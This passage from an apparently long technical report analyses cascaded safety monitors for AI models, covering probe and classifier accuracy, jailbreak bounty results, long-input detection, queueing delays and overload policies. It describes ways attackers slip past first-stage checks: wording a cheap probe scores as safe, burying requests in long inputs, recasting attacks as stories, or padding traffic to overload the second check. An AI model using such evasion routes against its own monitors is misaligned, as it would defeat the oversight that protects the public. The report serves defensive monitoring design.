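Putting either the running-average probe or the retrained layer in front of the largest classifier cut computation more than tenfold with no significant loss in accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The team thinks this is because the two checks made different errors, so the first removed more of the second's false alarms than of its correct detections.

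Probes also add less latency. A probe can screen an answer while the protected model is writing it, whereas a separate classifier has to process each new piece of text after it appears. The retrained layer needs an extra instruction at the end of the prompt, which adds some delay.

A serious caveat to the large savings is that the attack prompts came from people who were attacking other Claude models and had no access to these monitors. An attacker who knows about the first check can look for wording that it scores as safe, so that the query never reaches the stronger check. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point this out and warn that a gain on a fixed test set may not carry over. They say that only attacks aimed directly at the low-compute monitors would show how robust those monitors are.

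### Anthropic's four systems under attack

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic let testers attack four systems in turn and offered up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks. Each tester had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

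| System | Protected model | Relative compute | Refusals on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

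For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates to a Haiku classifier, the probe cascade combines the two raw scores with the weights given earlier:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.15. To cancel the probe's alarm, the classifier's score must be at least as far below zero as the probe's is above it, which makes the system harder to defeat by fooling the classifier alone.

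Anthropic tested this design on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment, where the system scores real exchanges but does not affect what users see. The test gives good evidence about computation and false alarms because it covers the traffic that the system would face in use. Attackers have no reason to adapt to a check that never blocks them, so the test gives little evidence about their behavior, and Anthropic relied on 1,736 hours of work by paid testers for that evidence.

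The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. If the older classifiers added about a quarter to the computation needed to serve the model, as in Anthropic's earlier work, the probe cascade adds less than 1%. It can therefore run on every exchange with little effect on prices or capacity.

The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the probe cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. But Anthropic's later version of the original system had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came before the cascade. The probe cascade also refuses slightly more exchanges than the two-stage version, about 0.05% compared with 0.036%.

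The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems. The newest system had one discovery in 198,000 queries, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries for its true rate. The interval is about 0.001 to 0.032 for the single exchange classifier and 0.003 to 0.021 for the two-stage cascade, so the three overlap almost completely. Even the difference between 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system and one in the newest could be due to chance. If both had the same true rate, a gap at least this favourable to the newest would appear about 15% of the time.

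The test conditions also differed. The four systems protected three different models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria. The extra help improved the quality of the submissions, so the cascades may have faced a harder test than the older systems. The new questions could have made the test easier or harder.

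Discovery times are also inconclusive. Testers took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability in the probe cascade and an average of 33 hours to find each one in the two-stage system. A tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions for only one of the three newer systems, the single exchange classifier, and that took 100 hours. However, specialists outside the bounty programme defeated the two-stage system.

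The probe cascade appears to provide protection roughly comparable to that of the earlier systems while using a small fraction of the compute. This is a large practical gain for a provider that could not run the earlier systems on all traffic, even if the cascade is no harder to break.

### Google's probes and very long inputs

Google DeepMind tested a probe cascade for Gemini on long inputs, which Anthropic's tests mostly left out. Anthropic cut its test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens when it compared probes with classifiers. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a short request for help with a cyber attack among whole libraries of harmless code.

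A probe that averages token scores over the whole input works badly on long inputs. If 100 tokens score 5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Using the highest score instead avoids this problem but causes false alarms, because one of the many tokens in a long harmless input may score high by accident. One probe that used the highest scores caught every attack in long inputs but flagged 44% of harmless long inputs.

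The team selected a design that takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long inputs. Google trained it only on short inputs; training on long ones cost 22 times as much. Anthropic's smoothing also requires several suspicious tokens close together.

The selected probe alone was roughly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that the team had instructed to detect attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of the two did better than either one, with a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of Flash's cost, which means only around 2% of queries went to Flash. The error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of queries to Flash, close to the share that Anthropic's probe escalates.

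The exact ranking is uncertain because the error bars are wide and those for most settings overlap. The team also drew the cost curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which can make the best setting look slightly better than it is. The conclusion that a small number of calls to a large model is enough seems safer, because Anthropic reached a similar result with different models, a different kind of harm and a second check trained for the task.

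Neither cascade solves deliberate evasion. Google had a language model rewrite attacks as parts of stories and checked that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, and Flash missed 21%. In a cascade, Flash can correct the probe only on queries in the uncertain middle band, so a disguised attack that the probe scores as clearly safe gets through. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Google has nonetheless deployed probes in Gemini, and the team recommends combining them with measures that act on users.

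### Probes that do more work only when unsure

A cascade can also sit inside the probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, start with an ordinary probe and add further terms only if its verdict is uncertain. With z now standing for the model's activations averaged over the prompt, the score is

s = w0 + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr·z)^k

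The first two terms are the ordinary probe, and the sums add terms of degree 2 and higher, up to 5 in the main tests. A term of degree 2 can represent pairs of activations that indicate harm only when they occur together, which an ordinary probe cannot do.

The system computes the ordinary probe first and converts s into a probability. If the probability is below a chosen limit τ or above 1 − τ, the system stops. Otherwise it adds the terms of the next degree and repeats the check. Every shortened version of the formula must be a good classifier, so the team trains one degree at a time and freezes the terms it has already trained. When the team trained the whole formula at once, the shortened versions were unreliable.

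The team tested four open models on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a classifier. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Protected model | Ordinary probe | With all extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
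| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

Stopping early gave scores close to those of the full formula, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt on average than an ordinary probe. The full formula has about 257 times as many parameters as the ordinary probe, so the relative saving is large. The absolute saving is small because even the full formula needs far less compute than a separate language model.

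The method is more useful for modestly strengthening the first check with little extra computation. On Gemma, the ordinary probe's score fell from 97.8 on examples held back from the training data to 88.0 on the test set, which used different data, and the extra terms recovered less than one point of that drop. Oldfield and colleagues studied mainly whole prompts, so their results do not show how the method would perform on an answer in progress or under direct attack.

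### First checks that miss a whole family of attacks

That drop on new data matters most when attackers invent an attack unlike any in the training set. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured this for attacks on websites. Security teams use a similar cascade there, with a fast check on every web request and a large language model or a human analyst as the slow check.

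The team removed each of seven attack families in turn from all the data used to train the fast check or set its thresholds. It then tested whether the fast check would escalate attacks from the missing family while escalating no more than 5% of harmless requests. The hardest case was path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file path to reach files that a website should not reveal.

ModernBERT, a small language model that the team trained as a classifier, escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks when its training data included others of that type, but 55% of the same attacks when the data included none. Over ten training runs that differed only in their random settings, the second figure ranged from 50% to 81%, although every run did almost perfectly on the attack families in its training data. A provider that tests only on known attacks therefore could not tell which runs were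 better at catching new types.

Many of ModernBERT's misses were also confident predictions, with 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks given a probability below 5% of being attacks. A cascade that escalates only uncertain cases would let these through. The team had calibrated the probabilities on familiar attacks, so they were accurate for those but not for a new family of attacks.

The best fast checks in the study were commercial models that answer a yes-or-no question with a probability and need no training on the customer's data. One of them, Jev, escalated 99% of the path traversal attacks. To save money, the team then put a cheaper check in front of Jev. This check forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, which selected the requests to send to the slow check.

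The share of path traversal attacks that reached the slow check fell from 99% to 79% with ModernBERT as the first check, and to 19% with a simpler classifier based on short sequences of characters. Forwarding 20% of the traffic at random would have sent about as many of these attacks to the slow check, so the simpler classifier was useless as a first check for them.

A public set of hand-written rules did much better in the same position. The rules aren't trained on attacks, so they had no gaps from missing training data, and the cascade escalated at least 89% of every attack family. It escalated only 73% of exploits for software flaws published in 2025 and 2026, compared with 98% for Jev alone. Among attacks that bypass a login, it escalated only 29%, because many of these look like ordinary requests and match no rule.

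Jev's advantage may be partly overstated, because its developer has not disclosed its training data, which could include these public attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues therefore tested Jev on nine exploits published after its release. Jev escalated all nine, which is encouraging, but nine are too few to settle the question. They also replaced the attack in exploit requests with a harmless value. Jev still escalated 37% of these, so it was reacting partly to the unusual shape of the requests.

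Jev was also slower and more expensive. Its median response time was 300 milliseconds, including about 205 of network delay. ModernBERT's median was 21 milliseconds on a laptop, and the simple classifier's was less than one. Screening a million requests with Jev cost about $26. The paper describes hosted models like Jev as better suited to checking a copy of the traffic than to holding up each request while the check runs.

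The fast checks also differed in how easily an attacker could overload the slow check, which the team assumed could examine ten requests a second. If a fast check escalates 5% of ordinary requests, about 200 requests a second would reach that limit. Clef, a competitor of Jev, escalated 97% of harmless requests when the team padded them with about 3,000 meaningless characters, so about ten padded requests a second would reach the limit.

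Web requests are shorter and more regular than chatbot conversations, so these percentages do not apply directly to AI providers. Anthropic's probes and small classifiers probably share the underlying weakness, because they also learn from examples of harm that their developers thought of. Anthropic's paid testers were free to invent new attacks, so its results are more reassuring than a score on a fixed test set. But the testers all worked on the same few questions, and a provider would learn more by also withholding whole types of attack from training, as this study did.

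### What current systems combine

OpenAI's more recent systems combine these approaches. OpenAI added probes to Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models released in July 2026. The probes concentrate on sensitive fields and can interrupt an answer, as GPT-6 Astra's do. The company also scans certain conversations as they happen and blocks outputs that cross its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports the same safeguards for the versions released a month later.

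SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds around it, occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers, such as an analysis of how different mutations affect a virus's potential to cause a pandemic. As with an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's own training was not enough to prevent this.

OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure is hard to interpret because "potentially harmful" can include much legitimate security work. A lower threshold would increase the number of blocks even if the checks were no better at distinguishing attackers from defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Like a second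 check, this option reduces the harm of a false alarm, but the user gets a weaker answer.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of its own system, and it planned to continue the search after release. Automated attacks can try far more variations than paid testers and can target the whole cascade, but they are less likely to find an approach that nobody has thought to include in the search.

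Monitoring still takes computation, even when the first checks need little. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to monitor all of the model's tool use for outside customers, looking for misbehaviour by the model itself. The company says this takes a significant amount of computation.

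## Waiting time when queries queue for the second check

The cost formulas so far leave out time, but an escalated query may have to wait behind others before the second check can start. We can calculate this delay using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

### The single-server queue

The basic model has one server, here a check that handles one query at a time in order of arrival. Queries arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a second. The check can handle μ a second on average, and its handling times vary at random (they follow an exponential distribution). The load is ρ = λ/μ. If ρ is below 1, the average number of queries in the line or under examination is

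N = ρ / (1 − ρ)

*Queues with inspection cost* (2025) uses this result to study customers who can pay to see how long a queue is before they join it. A new arrival has to wait for the N queries ahead of it and then for its own check. Each takes 1/μ seconds on average, so the mean time from arrival to verdict is

T = (N + 1)/μ = 1/(μ − λ)

The mean depends only on the spare capacity, μ − λ, so halving the spare capacity doubles the time. Some queries take much longer than the mean. In this model the share that takes longer than t seconds is

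S(t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

Setting S(t) to 5% gives the 95th percentile, the time that only one query in 20 exceeds:

t95 = ln 20 / (μ − λ) ≈ 3/(μ − λ)

The unluckiest 5% therefore wait at least three times as long as the average query.

### Adding the first check

In a cascade, the first check receives λ queries a second and the second receives eλ, where e is the escalation rate. When a queue of this kind is stable, queries leave it as randomly as they arrived, so the same formula works for both stages:

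T1 = 1/(μ1 − λ)

T2 = 1/(μ2 − eλ)

An escalated query takes T1 + T2 on average, and the average over all queries is T1 + e·T2. *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy* (2015) adds up a shipping container's inspection time the same way, multiplying the time at each later station by the probability that the container reaches it.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 queries a second and its second check can handle 60 a second.

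| Escalation rate | Queries reaching the second check, per second | Load | Mean time there | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.03 s | 0.1 s |
| 5% | 50 | 0.83 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 5.5% | 55 | 0.92 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 5.9% | 59 | 0.98 | 1 s | 3 s |
| 5.99% | 59.9 | 0.998 | 10 s | 30 s |
| 6% | 60 | 1 | no stable value | no stable value |

Raising the escalation rate from 5.5% to 5.9% sends four more queries in every thousand to the second check. This adds 7% to the check's work and makes the mean time there five times as long. At exactly 6%, the check could keep up only if queries arrived at regular intervals. With random arrivals, it is sometimes idle and can never make up the lost time, so the line has no stable length. At 6.5%, the line grows by about five queries every second. After an hour, about 18,000 queries are waiting, and a new one will wait five minutes.

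A small change in traffic can cause this. If a virus is in the news and more people ask about it, a first check that filters by topic will escalate most of their questions, even though its threshold hasn't changed.

An average over all users can hide long delays for escalated queries. At 5.9% escalation, the second check adds only 59 milliseconds to the average query, but the roughly one user in 17 whose query is escalated waits one second on average. A provider should therefore measure the delay of escalated queries separately. The formula for t95 also gives the capacity the second check needs, which is eλ + 3/t95. At 5.9% escalation, cutting the 95th percentile of this delay from three seconds to half a second requires a capacity of 65 queries a second instead of 60, an increase of about 8%.

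### Parallel machines and bursts

A real second check usually runs on many machines at once. If it takes two seconds to examine an exchange and the provider runs 120 copies in parallel, they still handle 60 exchanges a second in total. At 5.5% escalation, Erlang's standard formula for parallel servers implies that about a quarter of escalated queries have to wait for a free copy, and the average wait across all escalated queries is about 0.05 seconds. At 5.9%, nearly four in five have to wait, and the average is about 0.8 seconds. Parallel machines shorten the line at moderate loads, but the limit is still 60 a second, and each check still takes two seconds to run however many copies the provider adds.

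One large pool works better than several small ones, because separate pools can leave one idle while queries queue at another. If the provider splits the second check between two regions, each with half the capacity and half the traffic, the mean time in the single-server model doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds at 5.5% escalation.

Real traffic is also less even than the model assumes. A whole class may ask about the same homework, or one program may send hundreds of similar queries. Kingman's formula, a common approximation, multiplies the time in line by

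(ca² + cs²)/2

where ca² measures how irregular the arrivals are and cs² how much the checking times vary. Both equal 1 in the basic model. If ca² rises to 4, the time in line becomes 2.5 times as long, and the mean time at 5.5% escalation goes from 0.2 to nearly 0.5 seconds.

A longer surge causes longer waits. If the second check can process 60 queries a second and receives 70 a second for one minute, about 600 are waiting at the end and a new arrival waits ten seconds. When traffic returns to 55 a second, the check needs another two minutes to clear the backlog. The average for the whole hour is still only about 55 a second, so a provider that plans with hourly averages would not predict the backlog.

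### Models from border crossings and airports

*Modeling Security-Check Queues* (Zhang, Luh and Wang, 2011) studies how many travellers to send to a second inspection at border crossings between the United States and Canada. In the model, a first inspector sees every traveller and sends a proportion of them on to the second inspection. This proportion is the main decision variable because it affects both security and congestion.

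They proved that the expected cost of waiting is convex, which means that each further increase in the proportion adds at least as much waiting cost as the one before. The queue in the example behaves in the same way. If x queries a second reach the second check, one more escalation adds this much waiting in total:

μ2 / (μ2 − x)²

When 5.5% of queries are escalated, one more escalated query adds 2.4 seconds to the total time that queries spend at the second check. The extra query accounts for 0.2 seconds of this, and the other 2.2 seconds are added delay for the queries behind it. At 5.9% escalation, one more query adds 60 seconds.

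Each additional escalation adds more waiting than the last, but it normally adds less security, because a sensible first check escalates the most suspicious queries first. As the escalated share rises, the extra waiting therefore begins to outweigh the extra security at a single point, which is the best share. If waiting time were not convex, there could be several such points, and a manager who adjusted the share in small steps might settle on a poor one.

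A provider that would accept 2.4 seconds of its users' time to check one more query should escalate 5.5% of queries. One that would accept 60 seconds, 25 times as much, should escalate 5.9%. The best share therefore depends little on how the provider weighs security against delay, at least when the second check is already busy. To check many more queries, the provider has to buy more capacity.

Zhang and colleagues also sort capacities into "security-favorable", "security-unfavorable" and "security-infeasible", according to whether security and good service agree or conflict. The two goals can agree if the first inspector saves time by sending a traveller on, because sending on a somewhat larger share of travellers then shortens the first line by more than it lengthens the second. The goals always conflict in the example, because the first check does the same work on every query, escalated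 or not. The team found that its results hold approximately when each stage has several inspectors, which makes them more relevant to a pool of machines.

The speed of the first inspector can also be chosen. Olapiriyakul and Das (2007), in *Design and analysis of a two-stage security screening and inspection system*, modelled passenger screening at US airports, using a curve to describe how the first inspector's accuracy falls as speed rises. For a given arrival rate, their queueing model finds the best speed for the first inspector, the number of inspectors at each stage and the total cost. The main measure of performance is average waiting time. They also used the model to estimate the value of investing in faster inspection.

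A faster first check can make the whole system slower if it escalates more queries. Suppose a fast first check handles 1,250 queries a second and escalates 5.9% of them, while a more careful one handles 1,100 and escalates 5.5%, with the same detection rate. At 1,000 queries a second, the fast check takes 4 milliseconds and the careful one takes 10. Averaged over all queries, the second check adds 59 milliseconds after the fast check and 11 after the careful one, for totals of 63 and 21 milliseconds. The careful check is the better choice because it sends fewer harmless queries to the second check, where the wait is longer.

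AI providers have more freedom here than airports because they can often run more copies of an accurate first check, or use a probe. The trade-off remains when the first check is large enough to need its own machines.

### Delay before and during an answer

A chat user can notice two kinds of delay: the time to first token, which runs from sending the query until the answer begins, and the gap between tokens after that. A check on the query alone can lengthen only the time to first token, but a check on the answer can lengthen either delay, depending on how much text the system holds back.

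In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a small add-on that reads the protected model's activations and checks every token before release. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024, it added 2.33 milliseconds per token and lengthened the whole request from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or 12%. The added time per token was almost the same for prompts between 128 and 2,048 tokens long. A reader would hardly notice the extra delay per token. If the system instead held back the entire answer until it passed a check, the user would look at an empty screen for more than 19 seconds.

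Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check an answer in pieces of about one sentence with a separate language model, which takes 36 milliseconds each time. They estimated the added delay for an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 pieces:

| When the check runs | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Once, after the complete answer | 36 ms |
| After each piece, while the model stops and waits | 576 ms |
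| After each piece, while the model writes the next one | 36 ms |

The third method buffers each piece and shows it to the user only after it passes the check. The model writes the next piece while the current one is being checked, so only the last check adds delay. This works as long as checking a piece takes less time than writing one. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a piece in about 31 milliseconds, so the check falls slightly behind on each piece and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The table leaves out the wait while the model writes the first piece, which is about half a second at 20 tokens a second.

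Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, compared checking times with writing times directly. Their checks took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Of the two models they screened, the smaller wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds and the larger every 99.2, so even the slowest check kept pace. If r is the time for a decision and g the time per token, the number of extra tokens that reach the user before a block takes effect is about

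r/g − 1, rounded up, and never less than zero

These figures all come from tests without competing traffic. Wei and colleagues ran one request at a time, and Yu and colleagues replayed stored answers and added up average times. A live check runs on machines shared by many users, so queueing can change the result considerably.

On a single machine with a load of 0.9, the 36-millisecond check would take 360 milliseconds on average, including time in the queue (36/(1 − 0.9)). A model that writes 160 tokens a second finishes a ten-token piece in 62.5 milliseconds, and the check would take longer than that on average once the load passed about 0.42. To keep the overlap working, a provider must therefore leave much of its checking capacity idle or pool many machines.

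When the system does not hold text back, a longer wait for the verdict also lets more extra tokens through. In the example, the verdict takes 0.2 seconds at 5.5% escalation and one second at 5.9%. By the formula for extra tokens, the smaller of the two models gets about 20 extra tokens through in the first case and about 100 in the second. The larger, slower model gets about 2 and 10 through. Faster models are harder to screen in this respect because they write more text while the check is running.

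A cascade can confine most of the delay to suspicious answers. If only a probe's alarm can interrupt the answer, as with GPT-6 Astra, most users never wait for the second check, and the rest see a pause partway through. The pause lasts for the time in the queue plus the second check's running time, so the load on the second check still matters even if it receives very little traffic.

### What each kind of check can still prevent

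The large cloud services let customers choose between safety and speed. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for models on Amazon's Bedrock service. In the default, synchronous mode, the system holds each piece of the answer until it passes the check. In asynchronous mode, the system sends each piece immediately and runs the check in the background. If the check finds a violation, the system blocks the pieces that follow.

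Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the same choice for OpenAI's models on Azure. With the asynchronous filter, the warning comes within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text. Microsoft recommends that developers who use this mode add a way to remove text the user has already seen. This can keep a child or a distressed person from reading more, but it doesn't stop an attacker, whose program can save the text as it arrives.

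How much harm a late check can prevent depends on how soon the output becomes harmful. An asynchronous check can stop a long laboratory protocol before its important steps. It is much less useful when the harmful content fits in one line, such as a stolen password or a short piece of attack code. It is useless against an AI agent's command to delete a database, unless the system holds the command until the check finishes.

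Holding each piece back until it is checked can also let part of a harmful answer through, because the check runs on each piece before the rest of the answer exists. Across five sets of examples, Yu and colleagues' check caught 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences. On their own test set, which includes the model's written reasoning, it caught 55% within the first sentence and 90% within two. In the remaining cases, the user would have received at least two sentences that looked harmless at the time. This is usually tolerable, since the first sentences of a dangerous answer are often only an introduction.

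The same check also flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point. These test sets are harder than ordinary traffic, but a check that runs many times on each answer has many chances to raise a false alarm. A provider could hardly refuse that many harmless answers, so such a check would need a stricter threshold or a second check behind it.

Kavumba and colleagues try to gain time by predicting whether an answer will become harmful. For each partial answer in the training data, they had four language models write 16 possible continuations and a separate safety model score them. Their check learns to predict the average score, so it can flag an opening that usually leads to harm before any harmful words appear. Of 813 harmful answers, the largest version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Early flags are especially useful in a cascade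 because the second check can start while the text is still harmless.

Reviewing an answer after its release can still stop the next one, by closing the account or alerting investigators. This may help a lot against biological weapons and cyber attacks if OpenAI is right that attackers need many rounds of help. A review that takes an hour could interrupt a project that takes weeks, but it would be too late for an attack that an agent finishes in ten minutes.

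| Timing | Delay for the user | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the complete answer | The whole writing time plus the check | All harm that the check recognises |
| Hold each piece | The first piece plus its check, then little if the check keeps pace | Everything from the first flagged piece on |
| Check while sending | None until an alarm | The rest of the answer after the verdict |
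| Review after release | None | Later answers and further steps of the attack |

Because delay doesn't matter for the last method, it can also use the slowest and most accurate check, and its queue can grow during the day and shrink at night. The risk is greatest when a provider relies on this method alone against harms that a single answer can cause.

### When the second check is overloaded

No provider can buy enough capacity for every surge. When more queries arrive than the second check can handle, the provider can let them wait, refuse some, release some without the check, or raise the first check's threshold so that fewer reach the second. The provider should choose in advance, because otherwise the software will still do one of these by default.

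Suppose the escalation rate in the example rises to 6.5%, so that 65 queries a second reach a second check that can handle 60. As before, the first check escalates 95% of harmful queries, and the second flags 90% of the harmful queries and 0.9% of the harmless ones it receives. Under every policy except waiting, the provider sends 58 queries a second to the second check, which keeps the mean time there at half a second, and must handle the other seven differently. The figures for refusal and release assume that the provider picks those seven at random. The last row assumes that raising the first check's threshold reduces the share of harmful queries escalated from 95% to 94%.

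| Policy | Detection rate of the system | Harmless queries refused, per second | Delay for escalated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 85.5% | about 0.5 | 5 minutes after an hour, and growing |
| Refuse the excess | 86.5% | about 7.5 | 0.5 s on average |
| Release the excess unchecked | 76.3% | about 0.5 | 0.5 s on average, none for the excess |
| Raise the first threshold | 84.6% | about 0.5 | 0.5 s on average |

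Queuing queries for the second check preserves detection only if the system withholds the answer while the query waits. Otherwise, the user may read the whole answer before the check begins, which amounts to releasing it unchecked. Long waits also drive away honest users, while an attacker with a valuable question may be more willing to stay.

Refusing the excess queries protects best against harm, but it multiplies the number of wrongly refused users by about 15. The provider can make refusals less disruptive by asking users to try again later or offering them a weaker model. But if users' programs resend the query immediately, the load rises further and the overload lasts longer.

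Unchecked release is the most convenient policy for honest users, but it lowers detection by about nine percentage points here. The loss grows with the overload. If escalated queries arrived at twice the check's capacity, about half of them would go unchecked. An attacker who can deliberately cause the overload would benefit most from this policy.

Raising the first threshold also releases queries unchecked, but they are the least suspicious ones, so the loss in the example is one percentage point instead of nine. It is the best of the four for a moderate surge, provided that the first check's scores are reliable, which they may not be for a new kind of attack. When ModernBERT was trained without a family of website attacks, it gave many of them very low scores, so a higher threshold could release the attacks that most need the second check.

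Providers can also combine policies by setting a time limit. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a setup guide for software that passes queries between applications and AI models, gives an example with a two-second limit. The software has separate settings for whether a failed check lets the text through ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail closed"), and the example blocks it. In the queue with 60 checks a second, a two-second limit would affect only about one escalated query in 22,000 at 5.5% escalation. At 5.9% it would affect nearly 14%, or about eight a second. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because queries that time out shorten the queue for the others. The setting for failed checks therefore matters much more on busy days, when it determines what happens to a large share of escalated queries.

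Answers can also be released unchecked without anyone noticing. Microsoft advises developers to check each result for an error message indicating that the filters did not run. An application that ignores this message would treat an unscreened answer like any other. Ports have a similar problem. In a simulation in *Evaluating Different Cost-Benefit Analysis Methods for Port Security Operations* (2013), queue jumping at peak times wasted the effort put into searching more lorries.

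The right policy probably differs by type of harm. For weapons work and irreversible actions by agents, a provider should block when the second check doesn't finish in time, since one miss may do far more harm than many refusals. For milder content, it can first raise the threshold and release the rest, then send those released queries to the slower review, which can catch up after the surge.

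## Deciding which items get the limited expensive checks

Raising the first check's threshold is usually the best response to a moderate surge, but it is hard to know how far to raise it because a provider must decide on each query without knowing what will arrive next. Operations researchers have solved a version of this problem for airports.

### One passenger at a time

*A sequential stochastic passenger screening problem for aviation security* (McLay, Jacobson and Nikolaev, 2009) considers an airport that can give extra screening to a fixed number of passengers, called selectees. Passengers check in one at a time, and the airport learns each one's risk score only then. It must immediately decide whether to make that passenger a selectee, and it can't change the decision later. McLay explained in VCU News (*VCU Professor Co-Authors Report on Aviation Security*, 2009) that an airport with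 room for 100 selectees would ideally pick the 100 passengers with the highest scores, but it can't know who is still to come.

The aim is to maximize the expected number of true alarms, which are alarms for passengers who really are dangerous. Let a_t be the score of passenger t, treated as the probability that this passenger is dangerous, and let x_t be 1 for a selectee and 0 for anyone else. If the selectee check catches a dangerous passenger with probability L_S and the ordinary check does so with probability L_N, the expected number of true alarms is

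Σ_t a_t·(L_N + x_t·(L_S − L_N))

The airport's decisions affect only the part with x_t, so it should maximize Σ x_t·a_t, the total score of its selectees, without using more slots than it has. A slot is one use of the selectee check.

McLay and colleagues formulated this as a Markov decision process, a model in which the best decision depends only on the current state and not on how that state came about. Here the state is the number of slots left, s, together with the number of passengers still to come, n. Let V_n(s) be the highest total score the airport can expect from them. If a is the next passenger's score, then

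V_n(s) = E[max(a + V_(n−1)(s−1), V_(n−1)(s))]

The first option in the brackets is to select the passenger and use a slot, and the second is to keep the slot. V is zero when no slots or no passengers are left, so a computer can start at the end and work backwards. The airport should select the passenger when

a > V_(n−1)(s) − V_(n−1)(s−1)

The right-hand side is the expected value of keeping the slot for someone later.

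*A Multi-Objective Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem for Ebola Entry Screening* (Yu, 2016) derived a rule of this form for assigning quarantine places at US airports during the Ebola outbreak that began in 2014. Its score combines the probability that a traveller is sick with the number of contacts health workers would have to trace if a sick traveller were not quarantined. An AI provider could similarly rank queries by expected harm, which might put an unlikely but catastrophic request ahead of a likely but minor one.

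### A worked example

The rule comes from a theorem that Derman, Lieberman and Ross proved in *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (1972). Jobs of random value arrive one by one, and a manager must assign each to a worker, who is then no longer available. Giving a passenger a slot is like assigning a job to a worker who always succeeds, and leaving a passenger without one is like assigning the job to a worker who always fails.

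Suppose an airport has one slot and expects four passengers, whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Real scores would be far smaller, but dividing all of them by a million would simply divide the thresholds by a million too. The calculation starts with the last passenger:

- If the slot is still free when the fourth passenger arrives, the airport has no reason to save it. The threshold is 0, and the expected score is 0.5.
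- The third passenger should get the slot if their score is above 0.5. This happens half the time, with an average score of 0.75. Otherwise the airport waits and expects 0.5. The average of the two is 0.625.
- The second passenger's threshold is therefore 0.625. A score exceeds it 37.5% of the time and then averages 0.8125, so the expected result is 0.375 × 0.8125 + 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.695.
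- The first passenger's threshold is 0.695.

With these thresholds, the selectee's score averages 0.742. An airport that could see all four scores in advance would average 0.8, and one that picked at random would average 0.5. The best fixed threshold, about 0.53, averages 0.705, partly because it leaves the slot unused on about 8% of days.

With more than one slot, the threshold also depends on how many remain:

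| Passengers left, including this one | Threshold with one slot | Threshold with two slots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the airport uses one of its two slots on the first passenger, the threshold for the second rises from 0.375 to 0.625.

### More than two classes, and scores that change

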